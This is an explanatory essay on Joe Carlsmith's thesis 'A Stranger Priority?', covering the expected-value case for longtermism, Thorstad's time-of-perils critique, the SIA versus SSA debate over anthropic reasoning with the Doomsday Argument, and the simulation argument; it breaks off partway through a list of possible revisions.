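# Joe Carlsmith's "A Stranger Priority?": anthropic reasoning, simulation, acausal influence and infinite ethics as tests of longtermism

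## The case for longtermism and what the thesis asks of it

Longtermism is the view that making the far future go better is one of the most important moral tasks we have today. Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* most important. The view's main following is in the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have. *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith's Oxford doctoral thesis in philosophy, argues that the reasoning behind longtermism, if followed further, leads to stranger conclusions, some of which pose problems for longtermism itself.

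Carlsmith submitted the thesis in late 2022 and completed the degree in 2023. It consists of three long essays that began as posts on his blog, though he rewrote the second entirely. The first is about anthropic reasoning, or what people should believe about the world given that they exist in it. The second is about whether we live in a computer simulation, and the third is about what happens to ethics if the world is infinite. There is no chapter on acausal influence, which is the bearing your choice has on what others do when their choices are correlated with yours but not caused by it. Carlsmith discusses it in the infinite ethics chapter, a page of the conclusion and separate essays. He criticises longtermism from the inside, since one of his supervisors, Hilary Greaves, had co-written a leading defence of strong longtermism, and he thanks several of the view's other architects in the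 acknowledgements.

Carlsmith then worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which supplied most of the money in effective altruism. In a November 2025 post, he announced that he was moving to the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, and Forethought's profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, lists this as his current work. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), on which he is one of two lead authors, sets out the values Anthropic intends the model to have.

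### Two premises

Carlsmith divides the argument for longtermism into an empirical premise and a normative one. The empirical premise is that people alive now can, in expectation, improve the lives of a very large but finite number of future people. "In expectation" refers to expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Effective altruists already reason this way on a small scale. They choose a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives over saving one life for certain, because the gamble saves ten lives in expectation (0.01 × 1,000).

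The probabilities in such a sum are credences, or degrees of belief. A person starts with a prior, which is their credence before seeing some piece of evidence, that humanity will settle the galaxy, and revises it when the evidence arrives. Longtermists base their prior on ordinary science, according to which the stars will burn for billions more years. Much of the thesis concerns evidence that this picture leaves out, such as the fact that you find yourself living so early in humanity's potential history.

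In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ could live there at once. Simulated minds would raise the figure. Bostrom estimates that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations a second from one star and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ a second, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated human lives each century.

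Suppose a project raises the probability of the smaller, biological future by one in a trillion. Its expected value is 10⁻¹² × 10²³, or a hundred billion lives. That is 100,000 times the expected value of a charity that is certain to save a million people.

Bostrom concludes that humanity should put safety ahead of speed, even though each second of delay forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of even one billion years is ten million years. Reducing existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently and drastically loses its potential) by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

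The normative premise is that the long-term future deserves the focus of our moral attention because so much is at stake in it. The premise follows most directly from total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them, so that adding a happy person counts as a gain. Bostrom thought that many other views would also support it, as long as they add up benefits across people and do not heavily discount later ones. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a careful version of the premise, on which people making today's most important decisions ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future and that does much more good there than in the near future.

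Person-affecting utilitarians don't reach this conclusion as easily. They think we have obligations mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, so they see no loss in the mere absence of future people. Bostrom estimated that, on their view, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, which is terrible but comparable in scale to poverty and disease. He recovered astronomical stakes for this view by allowing a 1% chance that people now alive will live long enough to enjoy the settled universe. That chance gives person-affecting utilitarians a reason to hurry settlement that total utilitarians lack.

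### Risk has to fall

Bostrom's sum takes it for granted that a humanity which gets through its present dangers will last for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad worked out how much hangs on this. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

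*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth 999. If a project cuts this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, the probability of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the expected gain is *fv*, because *r* cancels. Eliminating this century's risk (*f* = 1) therefore gains one extra century in expectation, however high the risk was. At 20% a century, the one-in-a-trillion improvement valued above at a hundred billion lives is worth less than one life.

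Richer and more populous centuries to come help less than one would think. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, a tenth off a 20% risk is still worth only four and a half times the present century. The sum becomes large only on what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis: risk is high now but will soon drop, and stay low. Thorstad calculates what it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth if it stands at 20% until the danger passes. The answers are in centuries of human life at today's value:

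| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Carlsmith largely agrees that longtermism requires a hypothesis of this kind, and he finds such hypotheses plausible, especially in light of what advanced AI may bring. For example, AI could put civilization under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. Thorstad mentions this route in a footnote but sets it aside as too big a topic for the paper, and the later version, *High risk, low reward*, does the same. Thorstad's doubts concern other routes to safety, such as settling other planets. That would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in ten thousand, compared with a total existential risk of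 one in six.

The two philosophers therefore agree on the arithmetic, but neither works through the deciding step. Carlsmith also gives it a footnote. The step is difficult because people who think extinction is likely also count misaligned AI among the largest dangers.

A longtermist could appeal to uncertainty, since on many assumptions even a one-in-a-million credence that risk will fall far and fast leaves an astronomical expected value. Thorstad accepts this but answers that each such discount removes some zeroes from the total, and several together may bring it down to the size of ordinary good causes.

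### The train to crazy town

Many people are reluctant to accept longtermism even though they don't dispute either premise. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who also worked at Open Philanthropy, described this reluctance by comparing philosophy to a train to crazy town, an image that caught on. The stops get stranger along the line, and passengers have to decide where to get off. Some get off before the stop where reducing existential risk takes priority over every other goal. Longtermists stay on, and Cotra added that "there may be further stops".

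Carlsmith cites four critics who think longtermists follow their arguments too far. The journalist Dylan Matthews accused those who focus on existential risk of falling for a "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit dominates the calculation. The blogger Scott Alexander decided he would rather give up philosophy than accept the philosopher William MacAskill's claims about population ethics. He wrote that if a clever proof showed his commitments required him to let seagulls peck out his eyes, he would refuse. Jim Holt objected that Ord's logic makes us "moral slaves" to the future, and Émile Torres stressed how odd it is to care about masses of digital posthumans in computer simulations when there are more immediate problems.

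Carlsmith is interested here in the sense that the conclusion is too weird, whether or not the critic can find the faulty step. That reaction has little effect on committed effective altruists. They already believe that becoming an investment banker and giving the money away can be better than becoming a doctor, and that failing to help a stranger in a poor country can be as serious as letting a child drown in front of you. They reached these views through argument, so they want an argument for rejecting a conclusion that seems too weird.

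Carlsmith instead suggests that longtermism may be "not weird enough" by the standards of the philosophy that produced it. He challenges the empirical premise on two grounds. Some rules for reasoning from one's own existence make a long human future look very unlikely, and we may be living in a simulation, with no such future to shape. He also challenges the normative premise by appealing to infinity, since 10²³ lives is a small number if an act has any chance of affecting infinitely many.

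This made Cotra more sympathetic to people who get off early. She had been more inclined to go all in on the astronomical waste argument before she saw that the same line of thought led somewhere too weird for her. Anyone who gets off just after longtermism has accepted discomfort as a reason to get off, and so has to explain why it was not reason enough one stop earlier. Carlsmith adds that the tools of reasoning themselves fail further on. People can make themselves accept a repellent conclusion if rigorous reasoning clearly leads to it, but in infinite cases the reasoning often leads to no clear conclusion.

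One reason to keep following arguments to odd conclusions is that effective altruists have, Carlsmith thinks, gained a good deal from doing so. Refusing to look at strange truths can also make well-meant help useless or even harmful. Common sense is not a neutral alternative, because it is full of philosophical assumptions, and what seems obvious to you and your friends would often look radical to people far away in time or space.

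Carlsmith has come to dislike the train metaphor. In an interview, Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris's *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (2023), he says that a train has one track and one order of stops, and that a passenger can be in only one place. He prefers a wilderness, with branching paths and a fair chance of getting lost. He would follow the strange arguments as far as they go, as clues, but set a much higher bar for acting on them. Before acting, he wants to feel that he really understands the idea and finds it convincing. He notes that many longtermists already do something similar when they favour work against engineered pandemics or great-power war, which also looks good for people alive today.

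This advice is sensible but rather hard to apply, because the bar is partly a feeling of conviction, which varies from person to person. Alexander could reply that longtermism itself doesn't meet the bar.

### Welfare and wisdom

Carlsmith separates two kinds of longtermism in the conclusion of the thesis. Welfare longtermism aims at the welfare of the finite number of future people we can affect. Wisdom longtermism aims at a much wiser and more empowered civilization, which could understand questions like those in the thesis and act on the answers, and it values that wisdom as a means. Most longtermists want some of both. In 2023 Carlsmith said there was quite a bit more to say in defence of longtermism than the thesis had explored, and he pointed to this distinction. He thinks the case for wisdom longtermism stands up better to the strange arguments.

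The main reason is that nobody has to know the answers first. If infinite stakes swamp finite ones, or if we should act with an eye to civilizations we will never meet, then welfare longtermists have been counting the wrong thing. But a wiser civilization would still be worth reaching, because it could discover this and would have more power to act on it. Carlsmith tells Wiblin and colleagues that the welfare of future people is a lower bound on what the future is worth. He also borrows Bostrom's remark that if you are digging a hole and a bulldozer is on its way, you should wonder about the value of digging. Similarly, if great advances in human understanding are close, work done now on infinite ethics may add little to them.

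Most of the practical advice stays the same, because a pandemic that killed everyone would also end the search for wisdom. When someone raises a strange new consideration, Carlsmith asks whether it supports doing anything better than leaving the matter to future people. This is a harder test to pass than whether the consideration could matter at all.

Thorstad objects that Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan rely on humanity growing wiser without explaining what wisdom is or why we should expect so much more of it. *High risk, low reward* considers particular virtues. Unity, for instance, would lead humanity to guard against extinction on everyone's behalf instead of one nation's, but Thorstad estimates that this would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, far less than the time of perils hypothesis requires. Carlsmith needs less than that, because his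 civilization only has to last long enough to learn something and use it, whereas Bostrom's has to last for a very long time. But Carlsmith also needs a reason to expect wisdom, and he himself warns that it is naive to assume that people who merely avoid extinction will go on to become wise and act well.

The plan could also backfire. Carlsmith grants that our descendants might learn that we should have been doing something else, when it is too late to do it. He bets against this because people who understand things better can usually deal with them better, and because the record of human learning, though mixed, is somewhat encouraging. He says a rigorous case would need probabilities for different kinds of future and estimates of how good each would be, and he does not claim to have made one. Outcomes that nobody has yet thought of make the estimates even harder. If those outcomes determine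 whether an act does good or harm on balance, even survival and learning are riskier bets than they look.

Carlsmith allows one exception to the policy of leaving questions to wiser successors. If we live in a simulation, or if nearly all civilizations at our stage fail to reach technological maturity, there may be no such successors whatever we do. The thesis itself raises both possibilities, and questions that depend on them cannot wait. His best guess is that a few people should work on the strange arguments now and check which of them matter today.

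## What our own existence says about the size of the world

In the first chapter of the thesis, Carlsmith compares two leading rules for anthropic reasoning, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) and the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). He finds neither attractive but argues that SIA is better. The choice matters to longtermists because SSA gives the most direct reason to doubt that humanity will have a long future.

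He opens with a case called God's extreme coin toss. You wake up alone in a white room and read a message on the wall saying that God tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, God created one person in a room like this, and if it landed tails, a million people, each in such a room. Assuming the message is true, how likely is heads?

Both rules start from a prior for each possible world and adjust it by counting observers. Let *n* be the number of observers in a world who are in your epistemic situation, meaning that they have exactly your evidence, including your experiences and apparent memories. SIA raises the probability of a world *W* in proportion to *n*:

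*p*(*W*) = *pr*(*W*) × *n*(*W*) / Σ [*pr*(*Wᵢ*) × *n*(*Wᵢ*)]

Here *pr* is the prior and *p* is the credence after the update. The sum runs over all the possible worlds, so that the results add up to one. SSA uses a fraction instead of a number. It requires a reference class, which is the set of observers you treat yourself as a random member of. If *r* is the size of that class, then

*p*(*W*) = *pr*(*W*) × [*n*(*W*)/*r*(*W*)] / Σ [*pr*(*Wᵢ*) × *n*(*Wᵢ*)/*r*(*Wᵢ*)]

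In the extreme coin toss, SIA implies that tails is a million times as likely as heads, so the probability of heads is about one in a million. Under SSA it stays at one half, because everyone in the reference class has your evidence whichever way the coin lands.

### Why the prior has to move

Carlsmith challenges the seemingly safer option of using neither rule and keeping the probability of heads at one half for a fair coin. In his example, God creates ten people however the coin lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones. On tails, all ten get red jackets. You see that your jacket is red.

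Seeing a red jacket is evidence for tails, since everyone would see red on tails but only one person in ten would on heads. SIA compares the number of people in red jackets, which is one on heads and ten on tails. SSA compares their share of the reference class, which is a tenth on heads and all of it on tails. Both put the probability of heads at 1/11, and staying at one half would ignore the evidence from the jacket.

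The rules disagree when the number of people varies. Carlsmith offers a picture of each, though he finds neither very satisfying. On SIA, you are one of a vast number of possible people in a hat, and every person God draws is another chance for you to exist. On SSA, you were going to exist in any world that contains someone with your evidence, and God then made you a random member of the reference class.

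The Sleeping Beauty problem shows that these sums count observers at a particular moment. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, the probability of heads is 1/3 under SIA, because tails contains two wakings like this one, and 1/2 under SSA. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports 1/3 and notes that an outsider who meets Beauty awake should reach the same answer.

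### The Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday Argument

Critics of SIA usually begin with the Presumptuous Philosopher, a thought experiment in which scientists are about to run a cheap test to decide between two theories of the cosmos. One theory implies a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion, and the evidence so far favours neither. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the scientists not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. If experiments then favoured the other theory by a million to one, she would still think the theory with more observers a million times more likely.

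Several philosophers consider this decisive. Milan Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, calls SIA ad hoc and finds the arguments for it flawed or inconclusive. Carlsmith agrees that the result is very bad, but points out that nobody should be certain of SIA, and that even a 10% credence in SSA would make the philosopher's bets much less extreme. His main reply is that SSA has the same fault.

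Suppose we know that Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and the two theories differ only in the size of the sphere, which is larger on the second. The extra observers can all tell that they aren't at the centre, so *n* is the same on both theories. SIA therefore favours neither theory, and only the experiment can help us decide between them. But the reference class is larger on the second theory, so a follower of SSA becomes extremely confident in the first.

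The Doomsday Argument has the same structure, with the extra observers in the future. Carlsmith imagines a 10% prior that humanity will die out after about 200 billion people have lived, and a 90% prior that it will last until 200 trillion have. People in the far future know that they live later than we do, so they don't add to *n*, but they make *r* a thousand times larger. SSA therefore multiplies the odds of early doom by a thousand, from 10:90 to 10,000:90, which raises its probability from 10% to about 99%.

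This is worse for longtermism than ordinary bad news about survival, because SSA penalises a future in proportion to its size. The update cuts the expected number of humans who will ever live from about 180 trillion to about 2 trillion. If the long future held a thousand times more people, SSA would make it another thousand times less likely, and the expected number would still be about 2 trillion.

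### Coins, boulders and puppies

If both rules lead to overconfidence about the universe, we need another way to choose between them. Carlsmith thinks SSA's other implications are stranger. In one case, you are the only person in existence, wearing a red jacket. God is about to toss a fair coin and will create a million people in blue jackets if it lands one way. SSA makes you almost certain that it will land the other way, since you would otherwise be a tiny part of the reference class. (Carlsmith's text mixes up the two sides of the coin, but this doesn't affect the argument.) He finds this much harder to accept than confidence about cosmology, because you are about to watch someone toss an ordinary fair coin.

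In Save the Puppy, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy that you can't reach, and the chance that it will swerve is one in a million. Beside you is a button that creates a trillion people in blue jackets. You firmly resolve to press it if the boulder doesn't swerve. Under SSA, this divides the odds that the boulder rolls straight on by about a trillion, so the odds are now about a million to one in favour of the puppy living. If you also accept evidential decision theory, the rule that you should do whatever would be the best news to learn you had done, you should pay for access to such buttons.

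SIA has a milder version of this problem. Suppose a machine will make a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms if the boulder swerves, and you are about to enter such a room too. Beforehand, SIA gives you no reason to expect a swerve. Once you are inside, it makes you confident that the boulder has swerved, but you will probably come out to find the puppy dead. Carlsmith admits this is uncomfortable. Still, SIA never leads you to think in advance that you can move the boulder by resolving to do something.

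He also finds an argument from Stuart Armstrong compelling. God puts ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, God kills the nine in blue, and if it lands tails, he kills the one in red. You survive. Both rules give a 10% chance that your jacket is red. Now suppose God never creates the people who would have died. SIA still gives 10%, but SSA gives 50%. It is hard to see why the chance that your jacket is red should depend on whether the missing people died or never lived.

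*SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists*, a later defence that draws on Carlsmith, adds that a follower of SSA would have to reject overwhelming archaeological evidence that most members of the reference class were Neanderthals. If most were, a random member would probably have been a Neanderthal, and the follower is not one.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

SSA's answers also depend on who is in the reference class. Suppose God flips a fair coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees on heads, or ten humans on tails. You are human. SIA gives heads a probability of 1/11. SSA gives the same answer if the reference class includes chimpanzees, but 1/2 if it doesn't. The Doomsday Argument is just as sensitive to this choice, since it would fail if the people of the far future were brain emulations and the reference class excluded emulations.

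If the reference class includes only people who have exactly your evidence, which might seem the least arbitrary choice, then *n*/*r* is always 1 and you can't learn anything from the red jacket. Carlsmith thinks SSA does best with the class of all observers, though that brings back the verdicts about coins and boulders.

Bostrom, who defends SSA, compares reference classes to priors. Reasonable people can start from different priors and still agree once the evidence is strong enough. Similarly, Bostrom hopes that some conclusions, such as the reliability of scientific observation, will hold for almost any sensible reference class, while the Doomsday Argument will hold only for some. Carlsmith thinks the comparison helps, but he considers it a serious disadvantage that SSA needs another subjective ingredient on top of priors, especially one whose meaning nobody can explain.

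Bostrom also allows the reference class to change as you learn more. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates one person in a red jacket if it lands heads, or one in a red jacket and a million in blue jackets if it lands tails. While you are in the dark, SIA makes you almost certain of tails. When the light comes on and you see that your jacket is red, SSA makes you almost certain of heads. Bostrom wants the probability of heads to be one half both times, so he first uses the class of people in the dark and then the class of people who know their jackets are red.

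Carlsmith objects that seeing red rules out a million possibilities on tails and none on heads, so your credence should change. The trick also has an implication that Bostrom rejects. Suppose God creates a million people either way, and gives all of them red jackets if the coin lands heads but only one of them a red jacket if it lands tails. Bostrom agrees that having a red jacket is then strong evidence for heads, but it would be no evidence if the reference class were people who know they have red jackets.

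### Looking for a third rule

Carlsmith would welcome a theory better than both, but he doubts that it could avoid the Presumptuous Philosopher. Anyone who answers 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty lets two wakings count for twice as much as one, and it is then hard to explain why a trillion wakings shouldn't count for a trillion times as much. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that every view except SIA has to accept the Doomsday Argument.

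The proposal in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, October 2026) fits this pattern. It multiplies the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of being that person rather than anyone else in the reference class. If each of *M* observers has a tiny chance *ε* of having your memories, the product is *εM* × 1/*M*, or *ε*. Because *M* cancels, you can infer from your existence only that there is at least one observer, so the Presumptuous Philosopher can't use her existence to argue that a world with more observers is more likely.

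They contrast this with a rule proposed by Radford Neal, which keeps only the first factor. Suppose you start by thinking that the chance of life arising on a suitable planet is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. Neal's rule would then make you 99.9% confident, from your existence alone, that the chance is above one in a thousand.

The Doomsday Argument still applies under the new rule. You know roughly how many humans came before you, so only one place in the order of births could be yours. The first factor therefore stops growing with the total number of humans, *N*, while the second is still 1/*N*. Brewer and colleagues describe the effect as mild, but on Carlsmith's figures it is the same factor of a thousand that raises the probability of early doom to 99%. The same reasoning applies to the coin that God has yet to toss. Brewer and colleagues accept that some people will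 draw badly wrong conclusions, but reply that any statistical method misleads the few who get unusual data.

They also claim that the choice of reference class makes no real difference, as long as the class is large enough for the question. The share of all people who are Welsh equals the share who are British times the Welsh share of the British, so widening the class only adds a factor. The argument works well for questions about shares, but it seems too strong for questions about numbers. Suppose God creates one human on heads and two on tails, with a million chimpanzees either way. If the reference class is humans, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. Including the chimpanzees lowers it to about 1/3, as Carlsmith had noted for SSA.

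In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues that observers have no special role in such reasoning, because the same inference applies to any set of things when we are unsure how one of them was selected. Brewer and colleagues agree, and say we could reason the same way from a single rock to rocks in general. This view spares us from deciding which beings are conscious, but doesn't tell us which rule to use.

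### Certain of infinity

SIA's own difficulties get worse as worlds get larger. If you give any nonzero credence to a world with infinitely many people in your epistemic situation, SIA makes such worlds outweigh every finite one, so you become certain that the universe is infinite, even though cosmologists regard the question as open.

Finite worlds cause problems too. Someone can describe a universe with an absurd number of hidden realms, each full of people having exactly your experience, and the number can grow faster than your prior probability for such a universe shrinks. Carlsmith compares this to a Pascal's mugging, with observers in place of benefits.

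SIA makes you certain that the world is infinite, but it then gives you no way to work out which infinite world you are in. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates an endless line of people. On heads, one person in every million has a red jacket and the rest have blue. On tails, everyone has red. You see that your jacket is red, which ought to favour tails, but SIA compares the number of people in red, and that is infinite either way. Comparing how common red jackets are within an expanding region of space would give an answer, but it raises further problems.

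SSA also breaks down here, because *n*/*r* becomes infinity divided by infinity. It can even make you certain that the world is finite once you know you belong to some finite part of it. Carlsmith takes some comfort in expected value and total utilitarianism having similar trouble with infinity. This is a reason not to single SIA out, but it doesn't show how to use SIA if the universe is infinite.

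### What happens to the long future

At least in finite cases, SIA blocks the classic Doomsday Argument. The number of people with our evidence is the same whether humanity ends early or late, so Carlsmith's priors stay at 10% and 90%. But SIA also favours worlds with many civilizations at our stage, which leads to a different argument for doom.

The SIA doomsday argument starts from the Great Filter, Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it so rare for lifeless matter to develop into a civilization that spreads visibly through space. We see no such civilizations, so at least one step must be very hard. If the hard step comes before our stage, there are few civilizations like ours. If it comes later, there could be a great many, nearly all of which die out or never expand. SIA favours the second possibility, as *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) argued. The abstract of her thesis, quoted in *Katja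 Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), adds that SSA also tends to raise the estimated risk of extinction, though some parameters give different results.

An early critic objected in *SIA won't doom you* that Grace's argument ignored what we know about our place in time. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, included the age of the universe in a model of civilizations that expand between galaxies. Let *γ* be the rate at which civilizations like ours appear, *q* the fraction of them that go on to expand, and *v* the speed at which they do so. The number that appear today in unoccupied space, as we did, is proportional to

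*γ* × *e*^(−*γqv*³*s*)

where *s* depends on cosmic history up to the present. The exponential is the share of space that nobody has occupied yet. Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude of *γ* as equally likely. Averaging over a wide enough range leaves a weight of 1/(*qv*³), and *s* drops out, so the date makes no difference after all.

SIA therefore divides the prior for each value of *q* by *q*. If you start out evenly split between a 10% and a 0.1% chance that a civilization like ours expands, the update leaves you 99% confident in the lower figure. If *q* is the product of the chances of passing several independent hurdles that every civilization faces, each of those chances gets the same adjustment, including the chance of survival. You therefore can't attribute the low value of *q* entirely to civilizations choosing not to expand.

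The same reasoning makes fast travel look unlikely, which Olson and Ord offer as a test. Someone evenly split between top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light should become 99.9% confident in the slower one. Evidence that very fast spacecraft are practical would count against SIA or the model, and so against the pessimism about survival. However, a perfect search of the sky that found no expanding civilizations would remove the prediction about speed but not the one about survival. We have already looked at the sky and found none, and Olson and Ord don't estimate how much that should count, so it is unclear how strong the test is.

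*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) uses the same conflict between SIA and our failure to detect alien civilizations to support another explanation, in which destructive "infections" limit the number of observers.

This kind of doom is less of a problem for longtermists than SSA's. In the example above, the average chance of expansion falls from about 5% to 0.2%. That is a large drop, but it doesn't grow with the number of people who would live after the expansion, so an astronomically large future still accounts for most of the expected value. The chance falls much further for anyone who takes much smaller values of *q* seriously. A practical worry is that if nearly every civilization fails at this point, many presumably failed despite seeing the danger and trying to avoid it.

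Carl Shulman and Mark Xu argue that SIA instead favours universes in which a civilization expands and simulates enormous numbers of people at our stage of history. If such a universe contained a trillion times as many people with experiences like ours as a universe of failed civilizations, SIA would favour it by a trillion to one, other things equal. We would then probably be simulated ourselves. This does little to help longtermists, since simulating a vast future would take far more computing power than simulating the present, and our simulators may never do it. If we are not simulated, Grace's argument still applies.

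Carlsmith doubts that the reasoning should stop there. A civilization obsessed with simulating this one moment of your life would contain even more people in your epistemic situation, and an infinite world would contain more still. He is unsure what SIA implies about our actual circumstances and wary of acting on it. But longtermists who use SIA to dismiss the Doomsday Argument would need some reason to trust it in that case and not in others.

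## Simulated people and choices shared with copies

Shulman and Xu need SIA to conclude that we are probably simulated. The second chapter of the thesis discusses an argument that uses neither SIA nor SSA. Carlsmith calls a person whose world is a computer simulation a "sim" and everyone else a "non-sim".

The best-known version of the argument is Bostrom's, from 2003. He assumes that sims could be conscious in the way we are, and that a technologically mature civilization could afford a great many of them. On his estimates, simulating the mental life of everyone who has lived so far would take at most 10³⁶ operations, and a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² a second. It could therefore rerun human history a million times a second. Bostrom calls such a rerun an ancestor simulation, and argues that at least one of three things must be true:

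- almost no civilizations at our stage reach technological maturity;
- almost no mature civilizations spend a noticeable share of their resources on ancestor simulations;
- almost everyone with experiences like ours is a sim.

Let *m* be the fraction of civilizations that mature, *w* the fraction of those that want to run ancestor simulations, *N* the average number that each of these runs, and *H* the average number of people who live in a civilization before it matures. The share of sims among people with experiences like ours is then

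*mwNH*/(*mwNH* + *H*) = *mwN*/(*mwN* + 1).

If 1% of civilizations mature and 1% of those run a million simulations each, *mwN* is 100 and about 99% of such people are sims. The formula can give the wrong fraction if the civilizations that run simulations had unusually small early populations, and Bostrom has since proposed fixes.

Bostrom thinks that if the third possibility is true, each of us should be almost certain of being a sim, because nothing in our experience suggests that we are exceptions. But in his paper he suggests dividing credence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, and in a later FAQ he put the chance that we are sims at about 20%.

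### Doubting the stars but not the computers

Bostrom's simulations save computing power by leaving out most of the universe. The simulators would show the stars only in as much detail as our telescopes can detect, omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, and edit the brain of anyone who noticed a flaw. A person who accepts Bostrom's argument therefore trusts scientists about planet-sized computers but doubts them about the stars, although the evidence for the stars is at least as good. The philosopher Jonathan Birch called this selective skepticism.

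The argument may also undermine itself. If we are sims, our physics describes a simulated world and is poor evidence about computers outside it. Suppose you are 99% confident in Bostrom's estimates and give a third of that credence to being a sim. Even if you give the remaining 1% to being a sim in a world where the estimates are wrong, you must be about 97% confident (33/34) that they are right if you are a sim, despite having little evidence about the computers outside the simulation.

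Carlsmith thinks both objections may have answers, but he would rather not rely on them. His own version of the argument makes no claim about how powerful future computers will be.

### A limit on credence

Carlsmith's version applies to any group you know you belong to (an "observer class") that meets three conditions. His main example is people who seem to live early in their civilization's history, before it reaches technological maturity.

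- **Membership:** your evidence includes the fact that you belong to the class.
- **Indifference:** if you knew only that you belong to the class and that a fraction *x* of its members are sims, your credence in being a sim should be *x*.
- **Admissibility:** the rest of your evidence should not change that credence.

Suppose God puts nine sims and one non-sim in white rooms and writes a different number from 1 to 10, drawn from a hat, on each one's hand. If you are one of the ten, your credence that you are a sim should be 90% before you look at your hand. It should still be 90% after you see that your number is 3, because the non-sim was no more likely than any of the sims to get that number.

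When the conditions hold, you can't give much credence to being a non-sim in a world where nearly everyone in the class is a sim. If *R* is the number of sims per non-sim, then

*p*(non-sim and *R*) = *p*(*R*)/(*R* + 1).

If a world has 999,999 sims for every non-sim, at most a millionth of your credence in that world can go to being a non-sim. So if you think there is a 20% chance that the world is like that, your credence that you are one of its non-sims can be at most one in five million.

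Carlsmith told Wiblin and colleagues that this is a constraint on what we believe, not an argument that we are sims. You can satisfy it by becoming more confident that you are a sim or less confident that there are many sims. The constraint also avoids SSA's trouble with reference classes, because it holds for every class that meets the conditions and so nobody has to pick one.

### Books, specks and squids

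Admissibility is the condition most open to dispute. Carlsmith tests it with a case in which scientists you have good reason to trust announce that humanity will one day run exactly a billion ancestor simulations. Many details of our history will be lost by then, so no sim will have the same books on the shelf as you. The sims' stars, unlike yours, will be fake. If you believe all this, you think you are a non-sim in a world where sims outnumber non-sims by a billion to one.

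Carlsmith argues that you can't reasonably believe all of it. The people on each simulated Earth hear a matching announcement that *their* stars are real. A non-sim is no more likely than a sim to have the books on your shelf. Your experiences are therefore equally likely on the original planet and on each of the billion simulated ones, so you have to divide your credence evenly among them.

One way to resist is to deny that people with the same experiences have the same evidence. Perhaps only a non-sim who looks at the sky has real stars as evidence. Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers reply that such evidence can be defeated. If you learned that aliens had put most people's brains in vats overnight, you could no longer assume that yours was still in your head. We haven't learned anything like that about simulations, so the reply is incomplete, as Carlsmith acknowledges.

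Carlsmith puts more weight on another case. You are a scientist about to press a button that will create a billion sims with exactly your present experiences, including the sight of the button. Carlsmith would not feel comfortable assuming that he was the original. In a variant, the scanner has a small fault, so the sims see different random specks of light from yours. On your way to the button, you find a note from a student saying that the fault is fixed. It would be strange if the note greatly changed your view about whether you were a sim. And if the specks don't matter, it is hard to see why the books would.

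In a case that is harder to accept, the government promises never to simulate humans and to run a billion simulations of squid people with tentacle arms. Carlsmith's best guess is that it isn't safe to believe the whole announcement, even though your hands show that you aren't a simulated squid. You might be a human simulated by lions, say, whose government wrongly expects to simulate squids. Before looking at any evidence, you have no reason to think this less likely than humans simulating squids who wrongly expect to simulate something else. But people on a billion simulated planets hear your government's announcement in the lions' world, compared with people on only one planet in the other.

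Carlsmith thinks the reasoning probably works in all these cases or in none, though he would welcome a good reason to treat the squids differently. One possible reason is that we can be fairly sure that books land on shelves regardless of who is a sim, but we know much less about which creatures would simulate which. But even if admissibility fails badly, you could still probably be a sim. If the ratio of sims to non-sims is a billion to one and your experiences favour being a non-sim by a million to one, the odds are still a thousand to one that you are a sim.

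### Are we almost certainly sims?

Suppose that before hearing any of this you took it for granted that you were a non-sim, but thought it 20% likely that most people who seem to live early in history are sims. Something has to change. Carlsmith sets out several possible revisions:

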